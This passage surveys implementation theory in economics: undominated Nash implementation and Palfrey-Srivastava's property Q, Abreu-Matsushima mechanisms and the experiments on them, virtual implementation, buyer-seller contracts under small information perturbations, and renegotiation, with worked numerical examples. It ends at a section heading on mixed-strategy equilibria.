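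Whether a strategy is dominated depends on its outcomes against everything the other participants could do, whereas a Nash equilibrium depends only on what each participant could obtain given what the others actually do. A change in how a participant ranks x and y can therefore make their equilibrium strategy dominated, which rules out the equilibrium even if its outcome is neither x nor y.

One round of this reasoning does not remove the unwanted equilibrium in state C, where Alice announces L because Bob plans to challenge. Bob's plan is not dominated, because it would win him y, his favourite, if Alice planned to choose y. But in state C, Alice's plan to choose y is dominated. Once Bob rules it out, challenging is never better for him than agreeing and is sometimes worse. A designer who uses this table has to assume that Bob also takes this second step.

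Stricter equilibrium notions can also remove equilibria that the designer wants. In Maskin's mechanism, a participant who names an acceptable outcome that they rank last may be using a dominated message. Maskin and Sjostrom report that Yamato modified the mechanism for three or more participants so that all its Nash equilibria are undominated.

### Property Q

Palfrey and Srivastava (1991), in *Nash Implementation Using Undominated Strategies*, found how little a correspondence must satisfy under this notion of equilibrium. Their condition, property Q, applies whenever F accepts some outcome in θ that it does not accept in θ′. There must then be a participant i and two outcomes a and b such that

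uᵢ(a, θ) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ) and uᵢ(b, θ′) ≥ uᵢ(a, θ′),

with at least one of the inequalities strict. Participant i must also not be indifferent among all outcomes in θ′.

Any reversal between a and b will do, even if neither outcome is acceptable in any state. Maskin monotonicity requires the test pair to include the outcome that drops out, and Moore and Repullo require a chain that connects that outcome to the pair. If nobody is ever indifferent among all outcomes, property Q requires only that F be ordinal, meaning that it cannot select different outcomes in two states unless somebody's ranking differs between them. The rule that maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs fails, because the outcome with the largest sum can change when no ranking does.

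Property Q is necessary for implementation in undominated Nash equilibrium. With three or more participants, property Q and no veto power are together sufficient. Palfrey and Srivastava list the Pareto correspondence, majority rule and plurality rule among the correspondences this result covers. No stage mechanism could work in the earlier plurality rule example, where no voter could start a chain from a. But two voters in that example did reverse their ranking of b and c, which is all that property Q requires.

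### How the mechanism makes lies dominated

In the version that Maskin and Sjostrom present, any two rankings a person might have disagree about some pair of outcomes. Each participant names an outcome, reports everybody's rankings, reports their own ranking a second time, and names three integers. The outcome is then determined as follows:

1. If everyone, or everyone but one, names the same outcome and the same rankings, and the outcome is acceptable under those rankings, that is the outcome.
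2. Otherwise, the first integers pick a participant, as in a modulo game. Depending on the total, this person gets either the outcome they named or the better of two outcomes that their neighbours named.
3. In the second case, the designer looks up which outcome is "better" in the person's second report if their own integer beats one that a neighbour named, and in their first report if it does not.

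Suppose Ann is selected, and her neighbours have named b and c. Her second report matters only in this situation, so lying in it can only hurt her and is dominated by telling the truth. Now suppose Ann prefers b to c but has claimed the opposite in her first report. She wants her second report to count, so she wants her integer to exceed her neighbour's. Naming 8 is better for her than naming 7 if the neighbour has named 7, and makes no difference otherwise. Any message in which she lies about herself is therefore dominated by the same message with a higher integer.

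If Ann's two reports agree, it doesn't matter which one the designer uses, so she gains nothing by naming a higher integer. In an undominated equilibrium, everyone therefore reports their own ranking truthfully. If the participants also agree on everyone's rankings, those rankings must be the true ones. If they disagree, the no-veto-power condition ensures that the outcome is acceptable, as in Maskin's proof.

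### Endless chains

This argument is odd because the truth need not dominate any of the lies it rules out. Ann's lie with a 7 is dominated by the same lie with an 8, which is dominated by the same lie with a 9, and so on, because there is no largest number. If Ben has reported false rankings and Cleo has reported something else, Ann may get an outcome she likes by matching Ben. The advice to avoid dominated messages gives her a reason only to lie with a larger number.

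Palfrey's survey *Implementation Theory* (1995) reproduces a smaller example from the same paper. Alice and Bob both rank a first and b second. In state θ Alice is indifferent between c and d, and in θ′ she prefers c. The rule accepts a and b in θ but only a in θ′. The mechanism is an infinite table that continues in the same pattern:

| | Bob 1 | Bob 2 | Bob 3 | Bob 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
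| Alice 1 | a | c | c | c | … |
| Alice 2 | c | b | d | d | … |
| Alice 3 | c | b | c | d | … |
| Alice 4 | c | b | c | c | … |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |

In both states, (Alice 1, Bob 1) is an equilibrium that leads to a, and (Alice n, Bob 2) is an equilibrium that leads to b for every n ≥ 2. In θ none of these messages is dominated, so both outcomes arise, as the rule requires. In θ′, however, Alice 3 dominates Alice 2, Alice 4 dominates Alice 3, and so on without end, which eliminates every equilibrium that leads to b. If the table had a last row, that row would be undominated and b would again be an outcome. Palfrey states that no finite mechanism can implement this rule in undominated Nash equilibrium.

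It is hard to believe that b would never be selected here. If Alice expects Bob to choose 2, she expects to get b with every message from 2 onwards, so she gains nothing by choosing a later one.

Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, objected to such constructions and proposed ruling them out by requiring mechanisms to be bounded, meaning that every dominated message is dominated by some undominated one. Every finite mechanism is bounded.

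Jackson's main result assumes even less about behaviour, only that people avoid dominated messages, and does not require them to be in equilibrium. Under this assumption, a designer can implement essentially every correspondence with unbounded mechanisms, but a social choice function implemented by a bounded mechanism must be strategy-proof, which means that reporting one's preferences honestly is best whatever others report. If every strict ranking is possible and the function takes at least three values, only dictatorial functions are strategy-proof.

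Results for correspondences are more positive. Mukherjee, Muto and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation in undominated strategies by bounded mechanisms*, showed that the Pareto correspondence can be implemented in this way. But Carroll (2014), in *A Complexity Result for Undominated-Strategy Implementation*, proved that the number of messages required can be arbitrarily large for some correspondences, even when a finite mechanism suffices and there are only two participants with two possible types each. There is therefore no analogue of the revelation principle to narrow the search for a mechanism.

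### A bounded mechanism for two people

Requiring a mechanism to be bounded is much less restrictive if participants must play a Nash equilibrium as well as avoid dominated strategies. Palfrey reports that every correspondence implementable in Nash equilibrium is also implementable in undominated Nash equilibrium by a bounded mechanism. In 1994, Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava found a mechanism for economies in which people divide goods and want more of them. It uses no integers and implements any ordinal social choice function that leaves everyone with something, including non-monotonic ones.

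In the two-person version, Alice and Bob each either report both people's preferences or name a pair of outcomes.

1. If both report preferences, each person gets the bundle that the rule assigns to them under the other's report, provided they have described the other's preferences as the other did. Otherwise they get nothing.
2. If only Bob names a pair of outcomes, he gets nothing. Alice gets her bundle from whichever of the two is better for her according to the preferences she reported for herself. The same applies with the roles reversed.
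3. If both name outcomes, both get nothing.

Naming outcomes always leaves a person with nothing, so it is dominated. Lying about one's own preferences is also dominated, because that report affects one's own bundle only under rule 2, where a lie may lead to the worse of two bundles. Both people therefore describe themselves truthfully, and each must match the other's self-description to avoid getting nothing. The only undominated equilibrium is for both to report the truth.

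To test this, suppose Alice and Bob share 8 loaves and 8 bottles of wine. Each values their favourite good at 2 per unit and the other at 1. If they have the same favourite, the rule gives each of them 4 loaves and 4 bottles. If not, each gets 5 units of their favourite and 1 of the other, and the rest goes to charity. Alice actually prefers bread and Bob prefers wine, so each should get a bundle worth 5 × 2 + 1 = 11.

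Suppose Alice and Bob each report that they both prefer wine. Each gets 4 loaves and 4 bottles, worth 12. This is a Nash equilibrium, and both prefer it to the outcome when they report truthfully. If Alice described herself honestly, Bob would get nothing for misdescribing her, but she would still get 12 because her bundle depends on Bob's report.

Dominance rules this equilibrium out only because Bob might name two outcomes, for instance one that gives Alice 2 loaves and 1 bottle and one that gives her 1 loaf and 2 bottles. Her lie would then get her the second bundle, which is worth 4 to her, instead of the first, which is worth 5. But Bob would get nothing for naming outcomes, so he has no reason to do it. If Alice first rules that out, she no longer has a reason to be honest.

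Maskin and Sjostrom call this the mechanism's "most disturbing feature", and I think most readers of the example will agree. Experience would not necessarily teach Alice to be honest, because lying does her no harm as long as Bob never names outcomes. Cabrales and Ponti, whom Maskin and Sjostrom cite, showed that evolutionary adjustment can lead people to the wrong Nash equilibrium in mechanisms that depend on weak dominance.

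Sjöström's 1994 mechanism avoids the problem when there are at least three participants. Each person reports their own preferences and those of two neighbours. The only dominated messages are those in which people lie about their own preferences, so nobody's reason to be honest depends on the possibility that someone else will send a dominated message. After these messages are eliminated, a second round removes strictly dominated messages (those that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do), which leads everyone to match what their neighbours say about themselves.

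Both mechanisms implement functions. A designer with a correspondence would first have to select one outcome for each state, which gives only weak implementation.

### Repeated elimination and small fines

Sjöström's mechanism needs two rounds of elimination. Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima showed that with many rounds, a designer can avoid integer games and use very small penalties. Glazer and Rosenthal criticised the idea in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms* (1992) with a simple game, which is also the easiest way to see how the idea works.

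Two players each choose red or blue. They get 480 each if both choose red, 240 each if both choose blue, and nothing if they differ. A planner wants them to choose blue, even though both would earn more from red. The planner divides the game into T equal pieces, and each player submits a list of T colours. For each position where the lists match, each player gets 480/T for red or 240/T for blue. The player whose first red comes earlier in the list pays a fine F, and both pay it if their first reds come at the same position.

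Take T = 8 and F = 90, so that each piece pays 60 for red and 30 for blue. Consider a player who plans to start with red:

- If the other player also starts with red, switching the first colour to blue loses 60 but avoids the fine of 90.
- If the other player starts with blue, switching gains 30 and cannot make the fine any worse.

Starting with red is therefore strictly dominated. Once both players know that neither will start with red, the same argument applies to the second place, then the third, and after eight rounds only blue is left. Neither player then pays the fine. The fine has to exceed 480/T, so 5 is enough with 100 pieces.

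The full mechanism uses the same device to obtain information. In a single message, each participant reports their own preferences once and everybody's preferences K times. With a small probability, a participant's self-report selects a lottery, and the lotteries are designed so that everyone strictly prefers the one that matches their true preferences. With nearly all the remaining probability, one of the K reports determines the outcome. The first participant whose K reports depart from the self-reports loses a small reward.

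Iterated elimination of dominated strategies first removes participants' lies about themselves, because these lead to a worse lottery. It then removes a false first report, which can affect only about 1/K of the outcome and forfeits the reward. It next removes a false second report, and so on to the last. As K grows, the possible gain from each false report shrinks, but the penalty stays the same.

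Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, proved that with three or more participants and weak assumptions about preferences, a finite mechanism of this kind can approximate any social choice function as closely as the designer likes. The result also covers mixed strategies, because nobody has a reason to give a strictly dominated message any probability. In a 1994 paper they achieved exact implementation by using small fines and eliminating weakly dominated strategies. The order of elimination can matter under weak dominance, but Maskin and Sjostrom note that it does not matter here.

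Glazer and Rosenthal doubted that people would reason through so many rounds. They suspected that players in the colour game would "abandon the logic of iterated dominance in favor of the focal point", which is red. The small incentives support their suspicion. If the opponent turns red at the fourth place, a player gains only 90 − 60 = 30 points by turning red at the fifth place instead of the fourth. With 100 pieces and a fine of 5, the gain is 0.2 points.

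Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, defended the logic of their mechanism. The known paradoxes about assuming that everyone is rational, and that everyone knows this, arise in games where people move in turn and may see a move no rational player would make. In their mechanism, everyone moves at once, so nobody sees such a move before choosing. Their "gut instinct" was that the mechanism would not do badly, and they called for experiments.

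Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, ran the experiment with 90 students, a fine of 90 and lists of 4, 8 or 12 colours. Each student played 14 paid rounds against different opponents. Theory predicts that lists of 8 and 12 will be entirely blue, but makes no unique prediction for lists of 4. But 29 of the 30 lists of 4 were entirely blue in the last round, while only about one in thirty of the longer lists was entirely blue in the last seven rounds. Most students began their lists with three or four blues and then switched to red, however long the list was.

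Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, repeated the test with 10 pieces and somewhat different payoffs. In paid rounds, 95% of the lists that students submitted were undominated, so nearly everyone took the first step. Only 15% of the games ended in the predicted outcome, although this share rose from zero in the first paid round to 30% in the last. Glazer and Perry had proposed a version in which players move in turn, because it might be easier to understand, but only 10% of those games ended in the predicted outcome.

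This test is demanding because the planner wants an outcome that is worse for both players. When Sefton and Yavaş instead used the mechanism to steer students towards a better but riskier outcome, it worked more often, and using more pieces helped, though behaviour was still far from the prediction. But the manager faces the same difficulty as the planner when the workers agree to call an easy job hard, and Glazer and Rosenthal were right about the colour game.

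### Accepting a small chance of a wrong outcome

"Virtual" in Abreu and Matsushima's title means approximate implementation, which is useful even with ordinary Nash equilibrium. Let outcomes be lotteries over a finite set B of basic alternatives. A correspondence F is virtually implementable if, for every ε > 0, the designer can fully implement a correspondence G whose lotteries match those of F one for one, with matched lotteries within distance ε of each other. If the hall and the garden are both acceptable, G contains one lottery that almost certainly gives the hall and another that almost certainly gives the garden, and each lottery is the outcome of some equilibrium.

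Matsushima introduced virtual implementation in 1988, and Sen and Abreu (1991), in *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium*, extended the definition to correspondences. In the version of the theorem that Maskin and Sjostrom prove, every ordinal correspondence is virtually implementable in Nash equilibrium if there are at least three participants, they all rank lotteries by expected utility, and none of them is ever indifferent among all the alternatives.

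The earlier example with seven voters shows why lotteries help so much. When two of them change their ranking from c > b > a to b > c > a, plurality rule drops a, although a has not fallen in anyone's ranking. Now suppose that when a should win, the designer selects a lottery instead, and compare it with another lottery:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected lottery | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Alternative lottery | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

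The two voters prefer the selected lottery before the change, because it gives c a better chance, but prefer the alternative afterwards. The selected lottery has fallen in their ranking, so monotonicity no longer requires the designer to keep it. These voters are test agents, and their test pair includes the selected outcome, as Maskin's mechanism requires.

The general argument has the same form. A person who maximises expected utility has flat, parallel indifference surfaces in the space of lotteries, and these tilt if the person's ranking of lotteries changes. If a lottery gives every alternative some probability, tilting the surface through it moves some nearby lotteries from below the surface to above it. At a corner of the space, where one alternative is certain, there may be no such lotteries, which is how rules that select an alternative with certainty can fail to be monotonic. Selecting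 a lottery slightly inside the corner avoids this problem. It also satisfies no veto power, since no interior lottery is anyone's favourite when everyone could do better by shifting a little more probability to their favourite alternative.

Lotteries also make "ordinal" a weaker restriction. Suppose Ann always ranks a > b > c, but in one state she likes b almost as much as a, and in another she likes it hardly more than c. She then prefers b to an even chance of a or c in the first state but not in the second. The designer can therefore respond to how strongly Ann feels about b relative to a and c, but still not to whether she feels more strongly than Ben does.

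The drawback is that the designer must carry out the lottery. A fine or a bad outcome that serves as a threat never occurs in equilibrium, but in the example c wins one time in a hundred, and the designer has to accept it even when all seven voters have made clear that a should win. That may be tolerable for a dinner venue, but if c is a disaster, even a tiny chance of it may be too much, and the participants would have good reason to ask for another draw. *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* later used lotteries and transfers in a finite mechanism that implements monotonic functions exactly.

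## A buyer-seller contract when the parties are slightly unsure

Most of the mechanisms described so far assume that participants know the state exactly. This assumption matters a great deal in contracts, where the participants write the rules themselves and a court only enforces them. Suppose a seller supplies a good whose quality both she and the buyer can observe but a court cannot verify, so the contract cannot tie the price directly to quality.

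Much of the economics of the firm starts from this gap. If the seller spends money on improving the good before the two agree on a price, the buyer can bargain for part of the benefit, so the seller invests too little. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that owning assets can reduce it, because an owner has a better alternative if the bargaining fails. But if a contract could make the price depend on quality, nobody would need ownership for this purpose.

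Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that a contract can do this even if the parties cannot describe the possible goods in advance, as long as they can foresee the possible payoffs. The contract specifies what payoffs each should get. Once the facts are known, one party fills in the details and the other may challenge them. For example, if the buyer claims to value a good at 10, the seller can offer him a choice between the good and 11 in money. A buyer who really values it at 14 takes the good, which shows that he lied. Large fines deter false claims and false challenges. The judge only has to see which option the buyer took.

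Their "irrelevance theorem" states that, under conditions met by most models in the literature, such a contract achieves the same payoffs as one that describes every contingency, as long as the parties can commit not to renegotiate. The theorem does not cover facts that affect nobody's preferences. In one of their examples, a widget is blue if the worker makes an effort and red otherwise, and nobody cares about the colour. A contract that mentioned colour in advance could reward effort, but no challenge can reveal the colour afterwards, because nobody's choices depend on it.

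### The contract when both are certain

Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, examine an example that comes from Hart and John Moore. The good is worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer and costs nothing to produce. The rule is that the good always changes hands and the buyer pays exactly what it is worth to him. This rule is not Maskin monotonic. When the value rises from 10 to 14, trade at a price of 10 does not fall in anyone's ranking, yet the rule stops accepting it. The contract therefore uses stages:

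1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If he announces "high", he pays 14 for the good and play ends.
2. If he announces "low", the seller either lets him have the good for 10, which ends play, or challenges.
3. If she challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good for 6. If he does, the seller receives the 6 and the fine. If he refuses, she pays the third party 9 as well, and a coin flip decides who gets the good.

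The table lists the buyer's payoff first. It counts the seller's half chance of keeping the good at its full value, as the paper does.

| Course of play | Good is worth 14 | Good is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| "Low", no challenge | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer accepts | −1, 15 | −5, 15 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer refuses | −2, −2 | −4, −4 |

If the good is worth 14, a challenged buyer accepts, since −1 is better than −2. The seller therefore gets 15 from challenging a lie and 10 from not challenging it, so she challenges. The buyer expects this and announces "high". If the good is worth 10, a challenged buyer refuses, so a challenge would cost the seller 4. She does not challenge, and the buyer can safely announce "low". Telling the truth is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

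### How small doubts undo honesty

Now suppose that neither party sees the value itself. Each gets a private signal, "high" or "low", that is very likely to be right. Let the two values be equally likely, and let ε be a small number. Aghion and colleagues first consider signals with these probabilities:

| Buyer's signal, seller's signal | If the good is worth 14 | If the good is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
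| high, high | 1 − ε − ε² | ε²/2 |
| high, low | ε | ε²/2 |
| low, high | ε²/2 | ε |
| low, low | ε²/2 | 1 − ε − ε² |

With ε = 0.02, the seller's signal is wrong about one time in 50 and the buyer's about one time in 2,500. A seller with a high signal is 98% sure that the good is worth 14.

Suppose the buyer always announces his signal honestly, and this seller hears "low". She infers that the buyer's signal was low, and Bayes' rule gives

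P(14 | buyer low, seller high) = (ε²/2) / (ε²/2 + ε) = ε / (ε + 2),

which is about 1%. An honest buyer's announcement is much better evidence than her own signal, so she now thinks that the good is worth 10. She also expects the buyer to refuse the good after a challenge, because he accepts only if he thinks that 14 is the more likely value. She therefore does not challenge.

A seller gains less from challenging the buyer when she has more reason to trust him. But if no seller challenges, a buyer with a high signal can announce "low" and pay 10 for a good that is almost certainly worth 14. Truth-telling is therefore not an equilibrium, however small ε is.

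The parties could also randomise. Aghion and colleagues prove that as ε shrinks, no sequence of equilibria approaches one in which the buyer is honest and the seller follows her own signal. But there is an equilibrium in which the buyer is nearly honest. With ε = 0.02, a buyer with a high signal lies about 6% of the time, and a seller with a high signal challenges about 80% of "low" announcements. At these rates, challenging is just worthwhile for the seller and the buyer is indifferent about lying. The buyer lies less often as ε falls. The designer would have little to worry about if this were the only equilibrium.

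### An equilibrium in which the buyer always lies

Slightly different signals produce an equilibrium that is much worse:

| Buyer's signal, seller's signal | If the good is worth 14 | If the good is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| high, high | 1 − ε² | ε² |
| high, low | ε²/3 | ε/2 |
| low, high | ε²/3 | ε/2 |
| low, low | ε²/3 | 1 − ε − ε² |

When the signals disagree, the good is now almost certainly worth 10. With ε = 0.02, a buyer with a high signal starts out 99% sure that the good is worth 14. If he learned that the seller's signal was low, he would be 99% sure that it was worth 10:

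P(10 | buyer high, seller low) = (ε/2) / (ε/2 + ε²/3) = 3 / (3 + 2ε).

Suppose the buyer announces "low" whatever his signal, the seller never challenges, and the buyer would refuse the good if she did. To see whether this is an equilibrium, start from the end:

- **The buyer after a challenge.** He did not expect one. Suppose he concludes that the seller's signal was low. He then thinks that the good is worth about 10, so he refuses it.
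- **The seller.** A challenge would fail and leave her with about −2 if her signal is high and −4 if it is low. She gets 10 by not challenging.
- **The buyer at the start.** With a high signal, he gains nearly 4 by announcing "low" and nothing by announcing "high".

The good therefore sells for 10 even when both signals correctly show that it is worth 14, and the error does not shrink as ε does.

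Everything depends on what the buyer concludes from a challenge. Bayes' rule alone can't settle that, because in this equilibrium a challenge has probability zero. Aghion and colleagues use sequential equilibrium, which requires each move to be the best one given the player's beliefs, and the beliefs to be the limit of what Bayes' rule gives when people make every possible mistake with some tiny probability. Suppose a seller with a low signal challenges by mistake with probability δ, and one with a high signal with the much smaller probability δ². For a buyer with a high signal, the odds that a challenge came from a seller with a low signal are then

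(ε/2 + ε²/3)δ : δ².

With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.0001, these odds are about 100 to 1, and they grow without limit as δ falls. The buyer's belief therefore passes the test. If both parties knew the value for certain, the first number would be zero, and a buyer who knew that the good was worth 14 could not come to doubt it under any pattern of mistakes.

The bad equilibrium assumes that the seller with more to lose from a challenge is more likely to make one by mistake, which may seem odd. Aghion and colleagues show that the equilibrium also survives a stricter test, which rules out any belief that attributes an unexpected move to someone who could not have gained from it. It passes because a seller with either signal would gain from challenging if the buyer accepted. Their result establishes that the bad equilibrium exists, but whether people would play it is a question for experiments.

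### The general theorems

The same construction works for every rule that is not Maskin monotonic. If *a* is acceptable in θ but not in θ′, and has not fallen in anyone's ranking between the two states, then the plans that lead to *a* in θ are also a Nash equilibrium in θ′. A stage mechanism removes this equilibrium because somebody's planned response to an unexpected move would be irrational in θ′. But if that person is slightly unsure of the state, they can take the move as evidence that the state is θ, where the response is rational. In the example, refusing the good makes sense for a buyer who thinks it is worth 10.

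Suppose a mechanism implements F in subgame-perfect equilibrium when everybody knows the state, and F is not Maskin monotonic. Aghion and colleagues prove that there are then signal structures arbitrarily close to certainty under which the mechanism has unwanted sequential equilibria. In some state θ, the outcome of these equilibria after correct signals converges to one outside F(θ) as the signals approach certainty.

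Chung and Ely (2003), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, had already found a similar problem with undominated Nash equilibrium. In their example, Alice always ranks *c* > *a* > *b*. Bob ranks *a* > *b* > *c* in state 1 and *a* > *c* > *b* in state 2. The rule selects *a* in state 1 and *c* in state 2.

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Top | a | a |
| Alice: Bottom | b | c |

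In state 2, Top and Left form a Nash equilibrium with the wrong outcome, *a*. If Bob knows the state, dominance rules out this equilibrium, because Right is never worse for him than Left and is better if Alice plays Bottom. But suppose Bob thinks there is a tiny chance that the state is 1. If Alice knows the state and plays Bottom only in state 1, Left is better for him than Right. Left is therefore no longer dominated, so dominance no longer rules out the unwanted equilibrium.

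The two theorems differ in what they cover:

| | Subgame perfection | Undominated Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Correspondences, including functions | Functions only |
| Mechanisms | Finitely many stages and messages, with an extension to countably many messages | Any one-stage mechanism |
| Preferences | Any | If a person is indifferent between two outcomes in one state, they are indifferent in every state |
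| Unwanted equilibrium | Sequential | Undominated Bayesian Nash |

Both theorems concern exact implementation. The doubts in them change only what people know, not how they rank the outcomes in each state, so nobody prefers telling the truth or sending a particular message for its own sake. Each theorem guarantees that some small doubts are harmful, but not that all are.

Approximate implementation avoids the monotonicity problem. Suppose the contract cancels the trade with a small probability p after either announcement but leaves the payments at 14 and 10. When the good is worth 10, the risk of cancellation costs the buyer 10p on average, so he prefers it to paying 11p more for certain delivery. When the good is worth 14, the risk costs him 14p and he would rather pay the 11p. The outcome for "low" therefore falls below certain delivery at the higher price in his ranking when the good is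 worth 14 instead of 10, as monotonicity requires. A similar comparison works for "high". But if the trade is cancelled, both parties will want to ignore the cancellation and trade.

Aghion and colleagues, like Chung and Ely, give conditions under which a one-stage mechanism robustly implements monotonic rules. Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*, do so with a finite mechanism. These results do not help a seller who wants a price of 14 for one quality and 10 for the other, because that pricing rule is not monotonic.

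### Does the buyer know his own value?

The bad equilibrium requires a buyer who would revise his own valuation of the good after a challenge. Eccles and Wegner (2016), in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, object that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does. They consider participants who are unsure only about each other's preferences. They prove that, with two participants, any rule that can be implemented under certainty by a two-stage mechanism in which each participant moves once can still be implemented under this kind of doubt.

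In one example, a firm offers a worker a high or a low wage, and the worker accepts or declines. Workers with good prospects elsewhere would decline the low wage, so the firm offers them the high wage and the rest the low wage. This rule is not monotonic, because the high wage is every worker's favourite outcome. If workers know their own prospects and the firm is slightly unsure, it still nearly always makes the right offer. But if the firm knows and the workers are slightly unsure, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone gets the high wage, because a worker offered the low wage would take it as a sign of good prospects and decline.

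Chung and Ely reach a similar conclusion for dominance. If people know their own preferences, a message that is dominated under certainty remains dominated after any small change in what they know about others.

This defence only partly works for the buyer-seller contract, which has three moves. If the buyer knows the value for certain, he accepts the good after a challenge whenever it is worth 14, so the equilibrium in which he always lies disappears. But a seller who is slightly unsure would still defer to an honest buyer, so complete honesty is not an equilibrium. The equilibrium with occasional lies and frequent challenges remains. Eccles and Wegner consider a weaker standard that allows this, under which participants may randomise as long as the right outcome becomes almost certain as the doubts vanish.

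The strength of this defence depends on the contract. A buyer of paint probably knows how much he likes the colour. In hold-up problems, however, the value to one party often depends on something the other party did. Chung and Ely give the example of an employer whose future profits depend on a worker's effort. The worker knows how hard they worked, so they may know more than the employer about the employer's own prospects, and so about the risks the employer would want to take. Similarly, a seller who has skimped on materials may know more than the buyer about how much the buyer will value the goods.

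Maskin and Tirole assume that both parties learn the state, so the perturbation results do not contradict their theorem. They conjecture that even if the parties have different information, it won't matter whether they could describe the possibilities in advance. That would preserve their argument about foresight, but not the claim that a contract can get the parties to reveal whatever they observe.

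Aghion and colleagues see a role for ownership when information is far from complete. Suppose only the buyer learns whether the good is worth 14 or 10, the seller's investment makes 14 more likely, and whoever holds the good can get 10 for it elsewhere. If the seller owns the good, she can demand a price just under 14. The buyer pays it if the good is worth 14, and otherwise the seller gets 10 elsewhere. She therefore receives nearly all of the 4 that a successful investment adds. Without the outside option, the good would be wasted if the parties didn't trade, so an efficient contract must almost always transfer it to the buyer. The price can then hardly depend on the buyer's report, so the seller has little reason to invest.

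### When the parties can renegotiate

Stage mechanisms often rely on the threat of a wasteful outcome, which the parties have a reason to undo if it occurs. In the buyer-seller contract, suppose the seller has no use for the good, and the two split any gain from further trade equally. If the buyer refuses the good after a challenge and loses the coin flip, he can still buy it from her for half its value. When the good is worth 14, refusing gives him an expected ½ × 14 + ½ × 7 = 10.5 before the fine, while accepting gives him 14 − 6 = 8. He therefore refuses, the challenge fails, and the seller has no reason to challenge. The buyer can then always announce "low", even though both know the value exactly.

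Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, worked out how much renegotiation restricts a designer. They write h(a, θ) for the outcome the parties reach if the mechanism prescribes *a* in state θ. They assume everyone can predict h, that it leaves no further joint gains, and that nobody does worse than under *a*. A mechanism must then work when the renegotiated outcome replaces each outcome it prescribes. Renegotiation can remove the difference in preferences that a test pair relies on, but Maskin and Moore conclude that the loss of punishments is typically the more serious problem.

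With two risk-neutral people, the loss is severe. Once they bargain away all waste, they are dividing a fixed total, so whatever hurts one helps the other. No outcome can punish both for disagreeing, and with only two people the designer can't tell which one to punish.

Maskin and Moore apply this to investment. Suppose the seller can spend 3 to raise the value of the good from 10 to 14. The investment is worth making, but she will make it only if it raises her price by more than 3. A contract might set the price just below 14 and let the buyer refuse delivery. But the buyer can refuse a good worth 14 and then bargain the price down to 7. Without the investment the bargained price would be 5, so investing raises the seller's price by only 2, which is less than the investment costs.

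No other contract does better. Let x be the outcome when the buyer acts as if the value were 10 and the seller acts as if it were 14. If the value is 14, the buyer must not gain by bringing about x, so the high-value price can be at most what he would pay after x. If the value is 10, the seller must not gain by bringing about x, so the low-value price must be at least what she would receive after x. The gap between the two prices therefore cannot exceed the gap between the payments after x at the two values. If x is a trade at a fixed price, the payments are the same and the gap is zero. If x is no trade, the parties bargain and the gap is 7 − 5 = 2. A lottery between the two gives a gap between 0 and 2. In general, the seller can recover at most "fifty cents of every dollar" of benefit to the buyer.

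Joel Watson suggested in 2002 that "non-forcing" contracts, which leave the act of trading to the parties, show the limits of this approach. Serrano (2004), in *On Watson's Non-Forcing Contracts and Renegotiation*, replied that under full implementation, unwanted equilibria make such contracts fail whenever they go beyond Maskin and Moore's constraints.

Adding a third party who can receive money removes the obstacle, even if that person knows nothing about the good. In Maskin and Moore's mechanism, the seller announces the value. If she announces 10, the good sells for 10. If she announces 14, the buyer either pays 14 or challenges. After a challenge, the contract prescribes no trade, and the buyer pays the third party 8. The buyer and seller then bargain, and the buyer gets the good for half its value.

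| | Buyer agrees to pay 14 | Buyer challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Good is worth 14 | 0 | 7 − 8 = −1 |
| Good is worth 10 | −4 | 5 − 8 = −3 |

The table gives the buyer's payoffs after an announcement of 14. He agrees if the announcement is true and challenges if it is false. The seller therefore earns 10 from a true announcement and only 5 from a false one, so she is honest and her investment raises the price by 4. The two can still bargain over the good after a challenge, but they cannot get back the 8.

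With three or more participants, the designer can also identify a lone dissenter more easily. Maskin and Moore show that implementation in subgame-perfect equilibrium then no longer requires an outcome that is bad for everyone after renegotiation. A rule can be implemented if the necessary preference reversals remain after renegotiation, no two people share a favourite outcome, and the rule never selects anyone's favourite. The last two conditions hold in most economic applications.

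If the buyer and seller are both risk-averse, they don't need a third party to receive the payment. Instead, the buyer can pay the seller a random amount, which keeps the money between them but makes both worse off. The draw must take place immediately, before they can agree to cancel it. Maskin and Tirole use risk aversion in this way to extend their irrelevance theorem to contracts that the parties can renegotiate.

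Maskin and Moore disagree about whether such a gamble is feasible and whether renegotiation is unavoidable. Maskin, with Tirole, argues that fully rational parties should be able to commit not to renegotiate, and Moore, with Hart, argues against this. Having a third party receive the 8 is not a complete remedy either, because that party might collude with the buyer or the seller, and economists dispute whether a contract can prevent this.

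## What counts as success when participants randomise

Maskin's original proof covers only pure equilibria, in which each participant sends one definite message. In a mixed equilibrium, at least one participant chooses at random among messages that do equally well on average. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that most of the literature checks only pure equilibria. A mechanism that passes this check can still lead to bad outcomes when people randomise. Economists also disagree about whether an acceptable outcome that arises only by chance should count as implemented.

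### A mechanism that fails only in mixed strategies

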